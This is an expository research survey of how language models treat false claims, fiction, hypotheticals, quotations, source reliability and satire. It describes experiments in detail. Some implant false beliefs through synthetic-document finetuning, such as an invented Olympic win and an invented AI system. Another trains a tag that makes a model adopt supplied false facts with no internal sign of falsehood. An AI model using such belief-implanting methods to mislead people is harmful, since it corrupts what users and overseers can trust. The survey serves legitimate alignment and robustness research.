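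Another similarity described in the review is that plausible falsehoods make a stronger impression than implausible ones. People who read that the Pilgrims' ship was the Godspeed were more likely to retain the false name than people who read that it was the Titanic.

People and models differ, however, in the size of their errors. A person who read several fake stories under clear warnings might later have a vague memory of Sheeran as some kind of athlete, but it is hard to imagine them insisting nearly nine times out of ten that he won the final. Nobody has asked people to read 10,000 such documents, though, and the human experiments usually involve one exposure and a test soon afterwards.

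People and models also seem to process denials differently. According to accounts that Yoon and colleagues cite, people use the original answer to work out what to exclude. The models in their study mainly suppressed that answer instead, and could repeat it when the suppression was too weak or when a bias towards particular answers kept them from choosing another.

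## Fiction and hypotheticals

Someone debunking a claim wants readers to reject it, whereas a novelist wants readers to accept it for the length of the story and rarely denies anything. A model trained on novels therefore has to rely on cues other than denials to recognize that their claims are fictional.

### Truth in a story and truth in the world

"Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories but not in the real world, where Holmes never existed. "Conan Doyle wrote about a detective who lives in Baker Street" is a true claim about the stories. "Baker Street is in London" is true in both the stories and the real world. People usually leave out the words "in the stories", so a chatbot that says Holmes lives in Baker Street has made no mistake, but it would make one if it advised somebody to hire him.

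A novel set in a real city is the hard case because it mixes fact with invention. Suppose the novel about Ed Sheeran's Olympic victory opens on the night of the final. The author writes that the stadium is in Saint-Denis, that the track is purple, that Noah Lyles comes second, and that Sheeran celebrates in a bar behind the Gare du Nord. The stadium and the track are right, but Lyles actually won, and most readers couldn't tell whether the bar exists. The true and false sentences look alike, so readers have to rely on knowing that novelists tend to keep the geography and invent what people do. A model could learn this too by comparing novels with the many other texts about Paris. It should then infer from this novel that the track was probably purple, but almost nothing about who won.

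Literary scholars also argue that readers supply much of the fictional frame. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, summarise two of their theories. According to Catherine Gallagher, a name in a novel seems to refer to a particular person but actually refers to a type of person, so novels are about "nobody in particular". James Phelan argues that readers treat characters as people with their own goals while knowing that somebody invented them for a purpose. The Sheeran novel fits Gallagher's account badly, since its hero is a particular person with a real career. A model that had learned to treat names in novels as belonging to nobody would have the most trouble with books like this one.

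A hypothetical is a claim that someone supposes in order to draw an inference from it. A person who says "If Sheeran had won the 100 metres, his autumn tour would have sold out twice over" is asserting that a win would have sold more tickets, without asserting that Sheeran won. A careful reader takes only the claim about ticket sales from the sentence.

### Events that could not happen

A model could recognise fiction by noticing that its events are impossible. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether 11 models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families represent how plausible an event is. They used four categories of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, and with fire impossible. They call chilling it with yesterday inconceivable, because the words don't describe anything that could happen in any world.

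The method has three steps:

1. Take many pairs of sentences that differ mainly in category, such as baking a cake inside a freezer (impossible) and inside a sigh (inconceivable).
2. Record the model's activations at the full stop of each sentence, subtract one from the other, and average the differences over all pairs. The result is a direction in the space of activations, which the researchers call a modal difference vector.
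3. For a new pair, multiply each sentence's activations by this vector and add up the products. The sentence with the higher total goes in the first category.

The researchers built the vectors from one set of sentences and tested them on three others. In the five models with at least 2 billion weights, the vectors separated the categories at least as well as the sentence's probability did, and sometimes far better. This was also true of pairs designed to mislead, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words. The vectors worked less well in smaller models. During the training of OLMo 2 7B, a vector for inconceivable events appeared first, and the distinction between improbable and impossible events came last.

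The vectors also track how people judge borderline cases. Lepori and colleagues used a simple statistical model to predict what share of people would call each event possible, fitting it to all the other events. These are some of the predictions for Gemma 2 9B.

| Someone is about to... | People who say it is possible | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
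| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

A model with such representations can use them to set aside wizards and talking animals, but they don't help much with realistic fiction. A novel about a divorce in Boston might contain no improbable events. Sheeran's victory is improbable, but so are many of the true events in newspapers, because people seldom write about ordinary ones. A model that rejected every improbable claim would therefore reject many true news reports.

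### Statements that are neither true nor false

Some researchers treat fictional statements as a separate class. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, classify "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" as neither true nor false, although it is correct in the cartoon it comes from. They do this to keep the test about the real world, which matters most for their statements about medicines. One could also call the sentence false, because no such city exists. The class also includes statements such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", whose names the researchers invented so that they would not appear in any training text.

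They tested 21 open models on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. In one version of the experiment, they asked a model whether a true statement, such as that Surat is in India, was true, false or neither. They then asked again with 100 fictional or newly invented statements placed in front of the question as things to take as true. The retraction rate is the share of true statements that the model accepts on its own but no longer accepts after the 100 statements:

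retraction rate = (accepted before, not accepted after) / (accepted before).

The newly invented statements generally caused more retractions than the fictional ones, and retraction rates were often above 50%. A second version used linear probes instead of prompts. The researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, retrained it with the fictional or invented statements counted as true, and checked how many true statements it no longer classified as true. The invented statements again tended to cause more retractions, though the difference was clearer with prompts.

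These results suggest that models represent well-known fiction in a stable way. A hundred sentences about places like Bikini Bottom barely change what a model treats as true about Surat, but sentences about Norminsk, which don't fit anything the model has learned, change it more. Strange words in the prompt might also have this effect for reasons unrelated to truth. Dies and colleagues checked for this and concluded that low-level features of the wording can't explain the whole difference.

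A model can recognise that something is invented and still fail to use that knowledge. *Shared Imagination* (2024) tested models on paragraphs about concepts that don't exist. When asked directly, the models could often tell that a concept wasn't real. But when they answered multiple-choice questions about the same material, they were much less likely to choose the option saying that the concept didn't exist. These are older models, and newer ones may do better. The same gap could matter in training, since a model that can recognise that a text is a novel might not use that knowledge when learning from it.

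Models also produce fiction of a kind when they play a character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used linear probes to check whether playing a historical figure changes which statements a model represents as true. Prompts, examples in context and finetuning on a persona all made the model talk like the figure without changing the probe's scores much. Character training, which goes further, began to shift the scores, most clearly in larger models.

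This seems to conflict with a result of Slocum and colleagues, whose probe classified most false claims as true even in models that had only read them in a system prompt. The difference may be due to the prompts, because they tried to persuade the model that a claim was true, while asking a model to play a historical figure doesn't involve claiming that the figure was right about anything.

### What a model learns from novels

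Developers have trained language models on novels since the first GPT, mostly because they believe fiction contains varied language. Roland and So tested what fiction adds by training two BERT models from scratch on 2 billion words each. One was trained only on Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words from self-published novels. They then hid words in texts that neither model had trained on and tested how well each model predicted them.

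| Test text | Trained on Wikipedia only | Trained on Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 65% correct | 63% correct |
| Novels | 54% correct | 66% correct |

The small loss on Wikipedia doesn't show that the novels misled the model, because it had also trained on a quarter less Wikipedia text. The results for individual words are more informative. Even on Wikipedia, the model trained on novels was better at a few dozen words, including pronouns ("you", "she", "them"), words for speaking and thinking ("say", "know", "want") and the modal verbs "could" and "would". It did worse on some proper names, including "michelle" and "ronnie", which were among the five words where it trailed the other model most. A possible reason, based on Gallagher's theory, is that a Michelle in a novel is nobody in particular, so reading about her reveals little about any Michelle with a Wikipedia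 article.

When the researchers had the models generate sentences, about half of a sample from the model trained on novels contained dialogue, and another quarter described what characters did or thought. The Wikipedia model produced election dates and chart positions. So the first model learned a good deal from novels about how people talk and how writers describe what somebody wants or might do. The researchers didn't test whether it also picked up false claims from the plots. BERT is also tiny by current standards, and each model was trained on only 2 billion words.

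### Invented events in ordinary documents

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether invented content ends up in a model's answers. The researchers had GPT-4o invent events and the people and places involved, avoiding science fiction and fantasy, then write up each event as news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They continued training base versions of Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text.

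They asked the models questions about the events and limited the multiple-choice tests to questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without seeing the document. Accuracy improved, so the models had learned something from the documents that they could use in a different format. But they may not have learned the individual facts. Some results suggest that they learned what the invented events were like in general, which could help them pick the answer that most resembles the rest of the dataset.

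Accuracy improved least when the researchers trained models on structured lists of the facts, and more when they used the varied documents. Similarly, Zhang, Li and Wu found that plain statements about the capital of Andoria taught models an association but not much of a usable fact. The lists were also a smaller dataset, so the models went through them more often. Repetition may matter more than form, because when the researchers raised the share of invented documents to 50% or 100%, the models memorised them word for word and showed no sign of generalising. Slocum and colleagues also used a 50% share, and their models did use the false claims in other tasks, but those models went through a large, varied set of documents only once.

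The documents in *FictionalQA* describe invented events but don't present them as fiction. A corporate memo about an invented merger, for example, contains no sign that the merger never happened. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn from invented content when it makes up only a twentieth of the text, but it doesn't test whether presenting the content as fiction changes what they learn. Researchers could test this with the same pipeline by adding a sixth style, in which each event is part of a short story with a title, an author and some dialogue. If models trained only on the stories answered the questions as well as models trained only on the news articles, the fictional presentation would have made no difference.

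### The "real or fictional" test

Training on false documents can also affect how a model treats fiction those documents never mention, such as Harry Potter. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call this reality drift. They finetuned Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents about PRISM-4, an invented AI system from an invented company. Each of the four versions of the documents gave the system a different habit, such as promoting animal welfare or promoting itself.

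The researchers measured drift with 146 names that were not the subject of the documents. Fifty are real (Marie Curie, penicillin, Mount Everest), 49 come from well-known fiction (Harry Potter, Narnia, the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner*), and 47 are newly made up (Orrenhaus Labs, Fostinel Serum). For each name, they gave the model a question and the start of an answer, such as "Is Narnia real or fictional? It is", and compared the probabilities of the two possible continuations:

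score = p(real) / (p(real) + p(fictional)).

The full formula also adjusts for answers that take more than one token. The researchers averaged the score over seven wordings, such as "real or imaginary", and a few system prompts. They subtracted the average score for fictional or made-up names from the average for real ones. A model that never confused the two kinds of name would have a gap of 100 points. Reality drift is how much finetuning reduces this gap.

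| Model | Gap between real and fictional names, before and after | Gap between real and made-up names, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 85 → 39 | 87 → 31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87 → 50 | 78 → 23 |

In Qwen3-14B, the score for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%, and the score for the Tyrell Corporation rose from 3% to 53%. These numbers should be interpreted cautiously because the score compares only two continuations and ignores all others. For four of the seven wordings, the two continuations together typically had a probability below 5% in the original model. If "real" and "fictional" each had a probability of 2%, the score would be 50%, even though the model would almost always say something else.

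Nutter and colleagues therefore also let the models answer freely and had another model judge whether each answer treated the name as real, leaving out answers the judge couldn't classify. For Qwen3-14B, the share of answers treating well-known fiction as real rose from about 1% to 30%, compared with an average score of 53% on the original test. For made-up names, it rose from about 1% to 58%, close to the original test's 60%. So the drift still appears with a better measurement, but the headline figure for Harry Potter probably overstates how often the finetuned model would call him real.

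The gap also shrank when measured with linear probes, but mostly because the scores for real names fell. In Qwen3-14B's activations, the probe's average score fell from 76% to 60% for real names and rose from 45% to 50% for made-up names. In the answers, real names kept their high scores and the other names moved up towards them. It isn't clear why the two measurements differ in this way.

The drift might come from the invented names in the documents. Text that repeatedly treats an unknown company as real could teach a model that unfamiliar names usually belong to real things. This would explain why both models drifted further on made-up names than on famous characters, since many pretraining documents describe Harry Potter as a character and none describe Orrenhaus Labs. Finetuning on documents of the same style that mention only real companies and people could test this.

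The researchers suspect instead that finetuning on documents interferes with what the model learned in post-training. They trained a base version of Qwen3-14B on the animal welfare documents and did the post-training afterwards. The model still treated PRISM-4 as real, but its score for made-up names was only 5 points higher than that of a comparison model not trained on the documents. This result fits their explanation, but it would also fit if the later training had repaired damage that the documents had already done. Grafting and document tags, which reduce the drift without repeating post-training, fit either explanation too.

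The amount of drift also depends on the documents. When Nutter and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-14B on five of Mayne and colleagues' false claims, the gap between real and made-up names fell from 87 to 67 points, a much smaller drop than with the PRISM-4 documents. All of these tests use direct questions about whether something exists. A model that calls Hogwarts real might still leave it out of a list of British boarding schools, and nobody seems to have checked this.

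### An earthquake mistaken for a film

A model can also make the opposite error and treat as fiction something its training documents presented as fact. A member of Mayne's team described finetuning Kimi K2.5 on documents in which a magnitude 9 earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. The documents carried no warnings, and he found no obvious mention of fiction in them. When he asked the model about major events in the city that year, it often brought up the earthquake in its reasoning but dismissed it as fictional, for example as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*.

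This is an anecdote with no figures, and he now suspects that he set the learning rate too low for the claim to take hold. But it fits the idea that a model needs an existing fiction to assign a claim to. The earthquake contradicts everything else the model has learned about San Francisco since 2023, and a well-known film tells nearly the same story, whereas no film has Ed Sheeran winning an Olympic final. This would also explain why labelling documents as fictional failed in Mayne and colleagues' experiments. In those experiments, models occasionally treated other implanted claims as fiction, but adding denials to the documents didn't make this much more common.

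The two errors can occur together. Finetuning might make a model more likely to call things real in general, while the model still treats a particular claim as fiction because it resembles a famous plot. Running the real-or-fictional test on the earthquake model would show whether it had also become more likely to call things real.

### Facts supposed in a prompt

No published study seems to have finetuned a model on documents based on a hypothetical. The result might depend on where the supposition appears. In "If Sheeran had won, his tour would have sold out", the sentence itself marks the claim as hypothetical, much like a local negation, and "would" repeats that marking in every sentence that follows. An essay could instead open with "Suppose Sheeran had won" and continue for three pages in the plain past tense. That would be much more like a labelled document, and a model might learn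 from it that Sheeran won.

The closest evidence concerns false facts in prompts. Users who include one invite the model to reason from it, and a model that answers "according to the information provided" treats it much like a supposition. The original Qwen3-8B nearly always answered this way when it went along with a false fact. Sutradhar and Roger therefore trained it to stop using such wording, with documents that each contained a tagged line followed by a false fact.

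The documents were written as if the fact were true and never mentioned the tagged line, so a model could predict them well by treating whatever was in the tag as common knowledge. The facts covered 31 subjects and ranged from light travelling slower than sound to events set after the model's training data ended. The researchers also included some true facts, so that the tag wouldn't become a sign of falsehood.

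The tests used facts the model had not trained on. In one test, the tag contained the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and the user asked the model to plan an itinerary for Canada's capital, taking the altitude into account. On simple questions, the belief rate, which excludes answers that cite the prompt, was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

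The number of different facts seems to matter more than the amount of text. In a separate experiment with 40 facts, the rate was 0.21 with one document per fact and only 0.32 with 500 per fact. The latter run used 20,000 documents in total, twice as many as the run with 100 facts that reached 0.65. The two experiments used different test facts and somewhat different training data, so the comparison is rough. But a model plausibly needs to see many different facts to learn a general rule about the tag.

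The new habit was weaker than belief from ordinary synthetic document finetuning: the model gave up its claims more often when a user pushed back, and it cited the prompt more for events dated after its training data ended, probably because it had no other information about them. The result is also limited because the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On false facts from two public datasets, the belief rate also rose with the number of training facts but stayed lower.

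Sutradhar and Roger tested whether the trained model still represented a false fact as false without saying so. They translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". These terms were common when the original model processed text based on a false fact. In the trained model, they were about as rare when the tag contained a false fact as when it contained a true one. The test found no sign that the trained model internally marked the fact as false, though this doesn't prove that the model believed it.

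So training can make a model drop a frame it would otherwise keep. The model learned from the documents that text after this tag treats the tagged fact as true, and it applied this to facts it had never seen. Ordinary writing about hypotheticals rarely works this way, because writers keep the "would" and usually return to what happened.

The training also did less damage to the model's ability to tell fiction from reality than finetuning on a single false fact did. On a shorter version of the real-or-fictional test, with 24 real names, the model kept most of the original gap. This may be because the model could attach the false facts to the tag instead of to the world in general.

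## Quotation, satire and the reliability of the speaker

To judge whether "Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres" is true, a reader needs to know who said it if it is a quotation, or that the publication is satirical if it appears in *The Onion*, an American newspaper. Models can learn from their training text that some sources are more reliable than others, and this slightly changes what they learn from new text. But the experiments showing this use artificial data, and nobody seems to have trained a model on quotations or satire to see which claims it picks up from them.

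### Using a claim and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes "vaccines are dangerous" uses the sentence to make a claim about vaccines, while someone who writes "my uncle keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous" mentions it to say something about the uncle. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, found that language models often confused the two when detecting misinformation and hate speech, flagging posts that repeated a harmful claim in order to refute it. Prompts that taught the distinction reduced these errors. The study tested only classification, so it doesn't show what models would learn from training on such posts.

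A writer can mention someone's claim by direct quotation, which repeats the exact words, or by reported speech, which gives the content in the writer's own sentence. In reported speech, the verb determines what the writer vouches for.

| Sentence | What the writer vouches for |
|---|---|
| "I won," said Sheeran. | He spoke these words |
| Sheeran said that he had won. | He said something to this effect |
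| Sheeran claimed that he had won. | The same, with a hint of doubt |
| Sheeran knew that he had won. | He won, and he was aware of it |
| Sheeran didn't know that he had won. | He won, and he was unaware of it |
| Sheeran pretended that he had won. | He didn't win |

"Know", "realise" and "regret" are factive verbs. They commit the writer to the truth of the clause that follows, even when negated, as in the fifth row.

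All six sentences put Sheeran's name close to "won", so a model that learned only word associations would learn much the same from each. Training on next-word prediction should teach it somewhat more, because the verb affects what comes next. A story is likely to continue with a celebration after "knew that he had won", and with a correction after "claimed that he had won". The frame is in the same sentence as the claim, as in local negation, which mostly worked in Mayne and colleagues' experiments. But "claimed" doesn't deny anything, so it may be less effective than "did not" at preventing a model from learning that he won.

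Long quotations are probably the riskiest. In a printed interview, the speaker's name may appear once above a page-long answer in which nearly every sentence looks like a plain assertion. This is close to the layout of a labelled document.

Some evidence suggests that models learn misleading wording separately from the facts it accompanies. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on misleading Facebook posts that inflated an arson-related count for the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Even models that no longer gave the inflated count still produced the claim that people had been arrested for arson. When the researchers varied the count and the wording independently, the misleading wording led to this claim even with the count held at 24. The posts made the claim directly rather than quoting it, so the study does not test the effect of quotation.

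### What a speaker's word is worth

Rejecting every quoted claim would be a mistake, because most people quoted in newspapers are right about most things. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a speaker's word should change a reader's mind:

odds after = odds before × p(speaker says it | true) / p(speaker says it | false).

Suppose a race official would announce Sheeran's victory with probability 0.99 if it happened and 0.0001 if it didn't. The announcement multiplies the odds that Sheeran won by 9,900. The same claim from a man outside the stadium, who would make it with probability 0.5 if it was true and 0.25 if it wasn't, only doubles the odds.

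Language models judge a speaker's reliability badly even when the prompt states it. In an experiment from *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a Gemma and a Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions after reading which option a predictor had picked and how often it was right. With four options, and wrong picks spread evenly over the three wrong options, a pick from a predictor with reliability *r* should multiply that option's odds by 3*r*/(1 − *r*). This equals 1 at 25%, so the pick should make no difference, and 0 at 0%, so the model should rule the option out. Both models shifted substantially towards the predictor's pick at 25% and even at 0%, and they shifted further at 1% than at 5%.

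The models may have responded to the mere mention of an option, much as BERT completed "Talk? Birds can" with "talk". If so, they again had trouble telling use from mention, even though there was no grammar to misread.

*The SMeL Test* (2025) used a more natural task. Models read one reliable and one unreliable source and were told to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. When the reliable source was Reuters and the other was unknown, a grading model found that the unknown source had influenced 43% of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These models are more than a year old, but if models can't fully set aside a source they have been told to ignore, there is little reason to expect them to do so in training, where they get no such instruction.

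### Learning which sources are reliable

In a short post about his research, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov imagines pretraining text that contains a Wikipedia page that defines "bgn" as Charles Darwin and a post on the anonymous forum 4chan that defines "qwe" as Marie Curie. A person would trust the Wikipedia definition more. A model could learn to do the same, because Wikipedia pages tend to agree with other text and so are more useful for predicting it.

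*Taken out of context* (2023) tested a simple version of this. The researchers finetuned the largest GPT-3 model on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unattributed descriptions that agreed with one of the two sources. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20 and counted how often its answer matched TechNews.

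| Share of unsourced descriptions that agreed with TechNews | Answers matching TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model had worked out from evidence in other documents which source to follow, but it only had to recall a description. When the researchers asked it to behave the way the more reliable source said the chatbot would, early results were inconclusive.

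This experiment can't show whether the model learned less from BusinessNews or learned both descriptions equally well and chose between them when it answered. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tests in two stages whether the learning itself changes. It uses Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and facts about 4,000 famous people.

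1. They gave each person an alias made of random characters, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and wrote questions and answers that used the alias: "What did xyz do? Queen."
2. They wrote definitions, each consisting of a tag, an alias and a name. The tags were random strings too, so they had no meaning in advance.
3. For about 1,000 people, the definition had the first tag and the right name, so it agreed with the answers. For another 1,000, it had the second tag and a name that conflicted with the answers.
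4. In the first stage, they finetuned the model on these definitions and on the questions and answers, all as separate documents. The first tag now marked a reliable source and the second an unreliable one.
5. In the second stage, they finetuned the model on definitions of new aliases, about 320 with each tag, and no questions. All of these definitions were correct.
6. They asked the model questions about the new aliases.

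The model answered questions about aliases more accurately when their definitions had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, and the training loss was nearly the same for both kinds of definition. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changes how the model learns in the second. They describe the differences as "small but significant" and plot them without giving a single summary number. The gap was larger when they asked for the person's name directly than when they asked about details such as occupation or nationality.

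The effect was first noticeable in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. This is encouraging for current models, which are far larger, but part of the growth may occur because larger models have learned more facts. A model can only detect that "Socrates" conflicts with an answer about living in the UK if it has already learned some facts about Socrates.

One result from Krasheninnikov and colleagues doesn't fit the explanation based on trust. They also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked for the person's name, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers were unsure why. The model did do better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages into one. So the two-stage experiment shows that a model can learn to absorb less from a source that was wrong before, but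 it doesn't show that the model absorbs more from a source that was right than from an unfamiliar one. If the same thing happens with real text, a model might learn quite readily from a satirical site it has never seen.

The researchers also varied how well the tags matched the truth. When each tag was right half the time, it made no difference. When the match was 95%, the model relied on the tag more than on the answers in its own training text, and absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag better than correct ones with the unreliable tag. A model might similarly absorb an April Fools' hoax from a newspaper that is otherwise accurate.

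Definitions with the unreliable tag were always wrong in the main experiment, but the tag only partly stopped the model from learning them. After the first stage, the model did slightly worse on aliases with a wrong definition than on aliases with none, so it had absorbed some of the wrong names. The researchers suspect that simple association explains this. In a side experiment, they replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and trained only on the second set of definitions. The model learned the "is" definitions better than the "is not" definitions when asked for a name, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where the person lived.

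### Three explanations for the effect

One explanation is that the model learns what the tags mean. If the second tag comes to mean roughly "is not", the model should rely less on definitions marked with it. Krasheninnikov points out that this would explain why the model interprets definitions with the two tags differently, but not why training on them changes its weights differently.

The model might instead store all the definitions and learn to look up only those with the reliable tag. In a test of this, linear probes on the model's activations while it processed a question couldn't detect which tag an alias had been defined with, or whether it had a definition at all. The model therefore probably doesn't check the tag when it answers.

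The third explanation concerns gradients. The gradient of a document is the direction in which training on it moves the weights. If the gradients of a definition and of a question about the same alias point in similar directions, training on the definition also improves the answer to the question. The researchers measured this with the cosine similarity,

cos(*g*, *h*) = (*g* · *h*) / (|*g*| |*h*|),

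where *g* is the gradient of the definition and *h* that of the question. After the first stage, but before any training on the new definitions, the similarity was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. The effect also weakened as the researchers processed more documents per training step, which fits a theory that small batches push gradients into line. But larger batches lowered accuracy on everything, so that result is hard to interpret. The gradients do seem to be part of the mechanism, though it is unclear what aligns them.

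*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the same behaviour more abstractly. Abduction means inferring the hypothesis that best explains some observations, and here the hypothesis is that a source is reliable. The term describes what the model achieves and is compatible with any of the three mechanisms.

### The persona hypothesis

Tags are a crude stand-in for real writers, who don't begin every sentence with the same six characters. A model has to infer from the text itself what kind of person wrote it. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models do this and that it explains how they separate truth from falsehood without anyone labelling their training text. They call each source an agent. Agents who are usually right, such as the BBC and the *New York Times*, also tend to resemble each other in other ways,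 such as a formal style, and together they form a truthful persona. The hypothesis has two parts:

1. A model infers from the context whether the writer belongs to a truthful or an untruthful group, and continues the text accordingly.
2. It can only do this if truthful writers have features in common.

The evidence for the first part comes from testing Alpaca, an early open assistant, on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. A linear probe could predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, peaked at about 65%. This is better than chance but leaves a lot unexplained.

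Joshi and colleagues then finetuned Alpaca on some of the questions and tested it on others that were factually unrelated. They also tested the finetuned models on a second set of misconceptions. As controls, they finetuned Alpaca on two ordinary question-answering datasets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO.

| Finetuning data | Truthful on unseen TruthfulQA questions, rated by a model | The same, rated by people | Truthful on the second set, rated by people |
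|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| Truthful answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| Untruthful answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality can't teach a model anything about the weather, so something more general must have changed. The researchers attribute the change to the truthful persona. But the gain on the second set was only 5 points, with a margin of error of about 10 on each figure, so truthfulness hardly transferred there. The researchers also acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so some of the 35-point gain may come from a habit of saying no. The fall from 54% to 31% after untruthful finetuning is stronger evidence for the persona.

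To test the second part of the hypothesis, they trained a very small transformer from scratch on arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so applying one to 3 and 2 might give 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Every equation began with the name of an agent. In one version, some agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and others at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each agent was truthful about different operators, so no group was truthful in general. Both versions also had four agents whose training equations used only three of the four operators.

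When a truthful group existed, the model extended each agent's behaviour, truthful or untruthful, to the fourth operator. Without such a group, no clear pattern appeared, and the model gave false answers even for the most truthful agent. Linear probes found both the true and the false answer in the model's activations, whichever agent was speaking, so the model had apparently computed both and then gave the one that suited the speaker.

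This is the most encouraging result for quotation and satire. A model that works this way could store "Lyles" for reporters and "Sheeran" for satirists without losing either. But every equation given to the toy model started with the speaker's name, and its training data included plenty of text in which other speakers disagreed.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly built on the hypothesis without repeating these tests on large models. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* describes how a few harmless biographical questions and answers in the prompt, with no name attached, were enough to make a model adopt a persona. It also describes the Persona Selection Model, a 2026 proposal that models always adopt the persona that best fits the context, because pretraining taught them to imitate whoever wrote a text. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026)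 bases a new kind of probe on the persona hypothesis. It also cites a competing account in which models represent truth along many directions, some general and some specific to one subject. Joshi and colleagues' probe worked much better for economics than for stereotypes, so there may be several truthful personas with limited fields of expertise.

### Why a warning may not work like a source

If models can learn to discount unreliable sources, it is odd that labels fail so badly. Even when Mayne and colleagues labeled the story as coming from an unreliable source, the belief rate exceeded 97%.

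The labels in those experiments came without any text that contradicted the claims. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model on about 1,000 wrong definitions with the unreliable tag, along with answers that contradicted each definition, so the model could learn that the tag predicted disagreement. Mayne's team had no clear success when they added contradicting documents on a small scale, but Sutradhar and Roger's results suggest that a model needs many different claims to learn a general rule about a tag.

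Implicit meta-learning also changes how much a model learns from each document, but this may not be enough to prevent belief when there are thousands of documents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unlabelled document closes 0.1% of the remaining distance to full belief, and each labelled one half as much. After 500 documents, belief would be 39% without labels and 22% with them. After 10,000, it would exceed 99% in both cases. Penman's long training runs fit this explanation a little, but the invented novelists are evidence against it, because their labels failed after only six short texts each.

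The persona hypothesis suggests a further reason. In a labelled document, one speaker warns the reader, then a reporter describes Sheeran's race in a calm, formal style. To predict the report, the model has to continue in the reporter's voice. That voice probably resembles the one an assistant uses to answer factual questions, so what the model learns about one may carry over to the other. What it learns from a document in a well-known liar's voice might carry over less. This fits gabeorosan's informal finding that attributing a story to a known fiction writer reduced belief.

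To test whether implicit meta-learning would interfere with synthetic document finetuning, Slocum and colleagues had another model revise their documents in four ways. The model replaced the invented people and institutions with famous and credible ones, replaced them with believable invented ones, removed all signs of authority, or rewrote technical language in lay terms. The first three changes made no difference to belief. Lay language lowered it on some tests, especially one in which the finetuned model had to choose between two technically worded accounts, so the mismatch in vocabulary between the documents and the test may explain that result. Belief depended much more on whether the documents were consistent with one another and stated the claim directly.

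So any trust in sources that these models acquired in pretraining had little effect here. But the researchers compared credible sources with unknown ones and with no source, and did not include any that a model should distrust, such as *The Onion*.

### Satire

A satirical article presents a false claim as news to amuse or criticise. It usually has no label, so readers have to recognise the satire from the publication's identity and the absurdity of the details. The narrator is a deadpan reporter who vouches for everything in the article, although the author endorses almost none of it. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) takes the idea of the unreliable narrator from literary criticism and applies it to American and Australian satirical news.

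Programs have been able to detect satire with some success for years. According to *WISE* (2025), a study of how to tell satire from fake news, an early system with hand-written features reached an F-score of about 0.87. Such a system may partly learn the house style of a few publications. Satire can be much harder to detect without the rest of the article. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) tests models on single sentences that mix languages. Gemma 4 31B classified 62% of them correctly before finetuning and 74% after, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 40% to 68%. Mixing languages makes the task harder, so these figures probably understate how well models recognise an ordinary article from *The Onion*.

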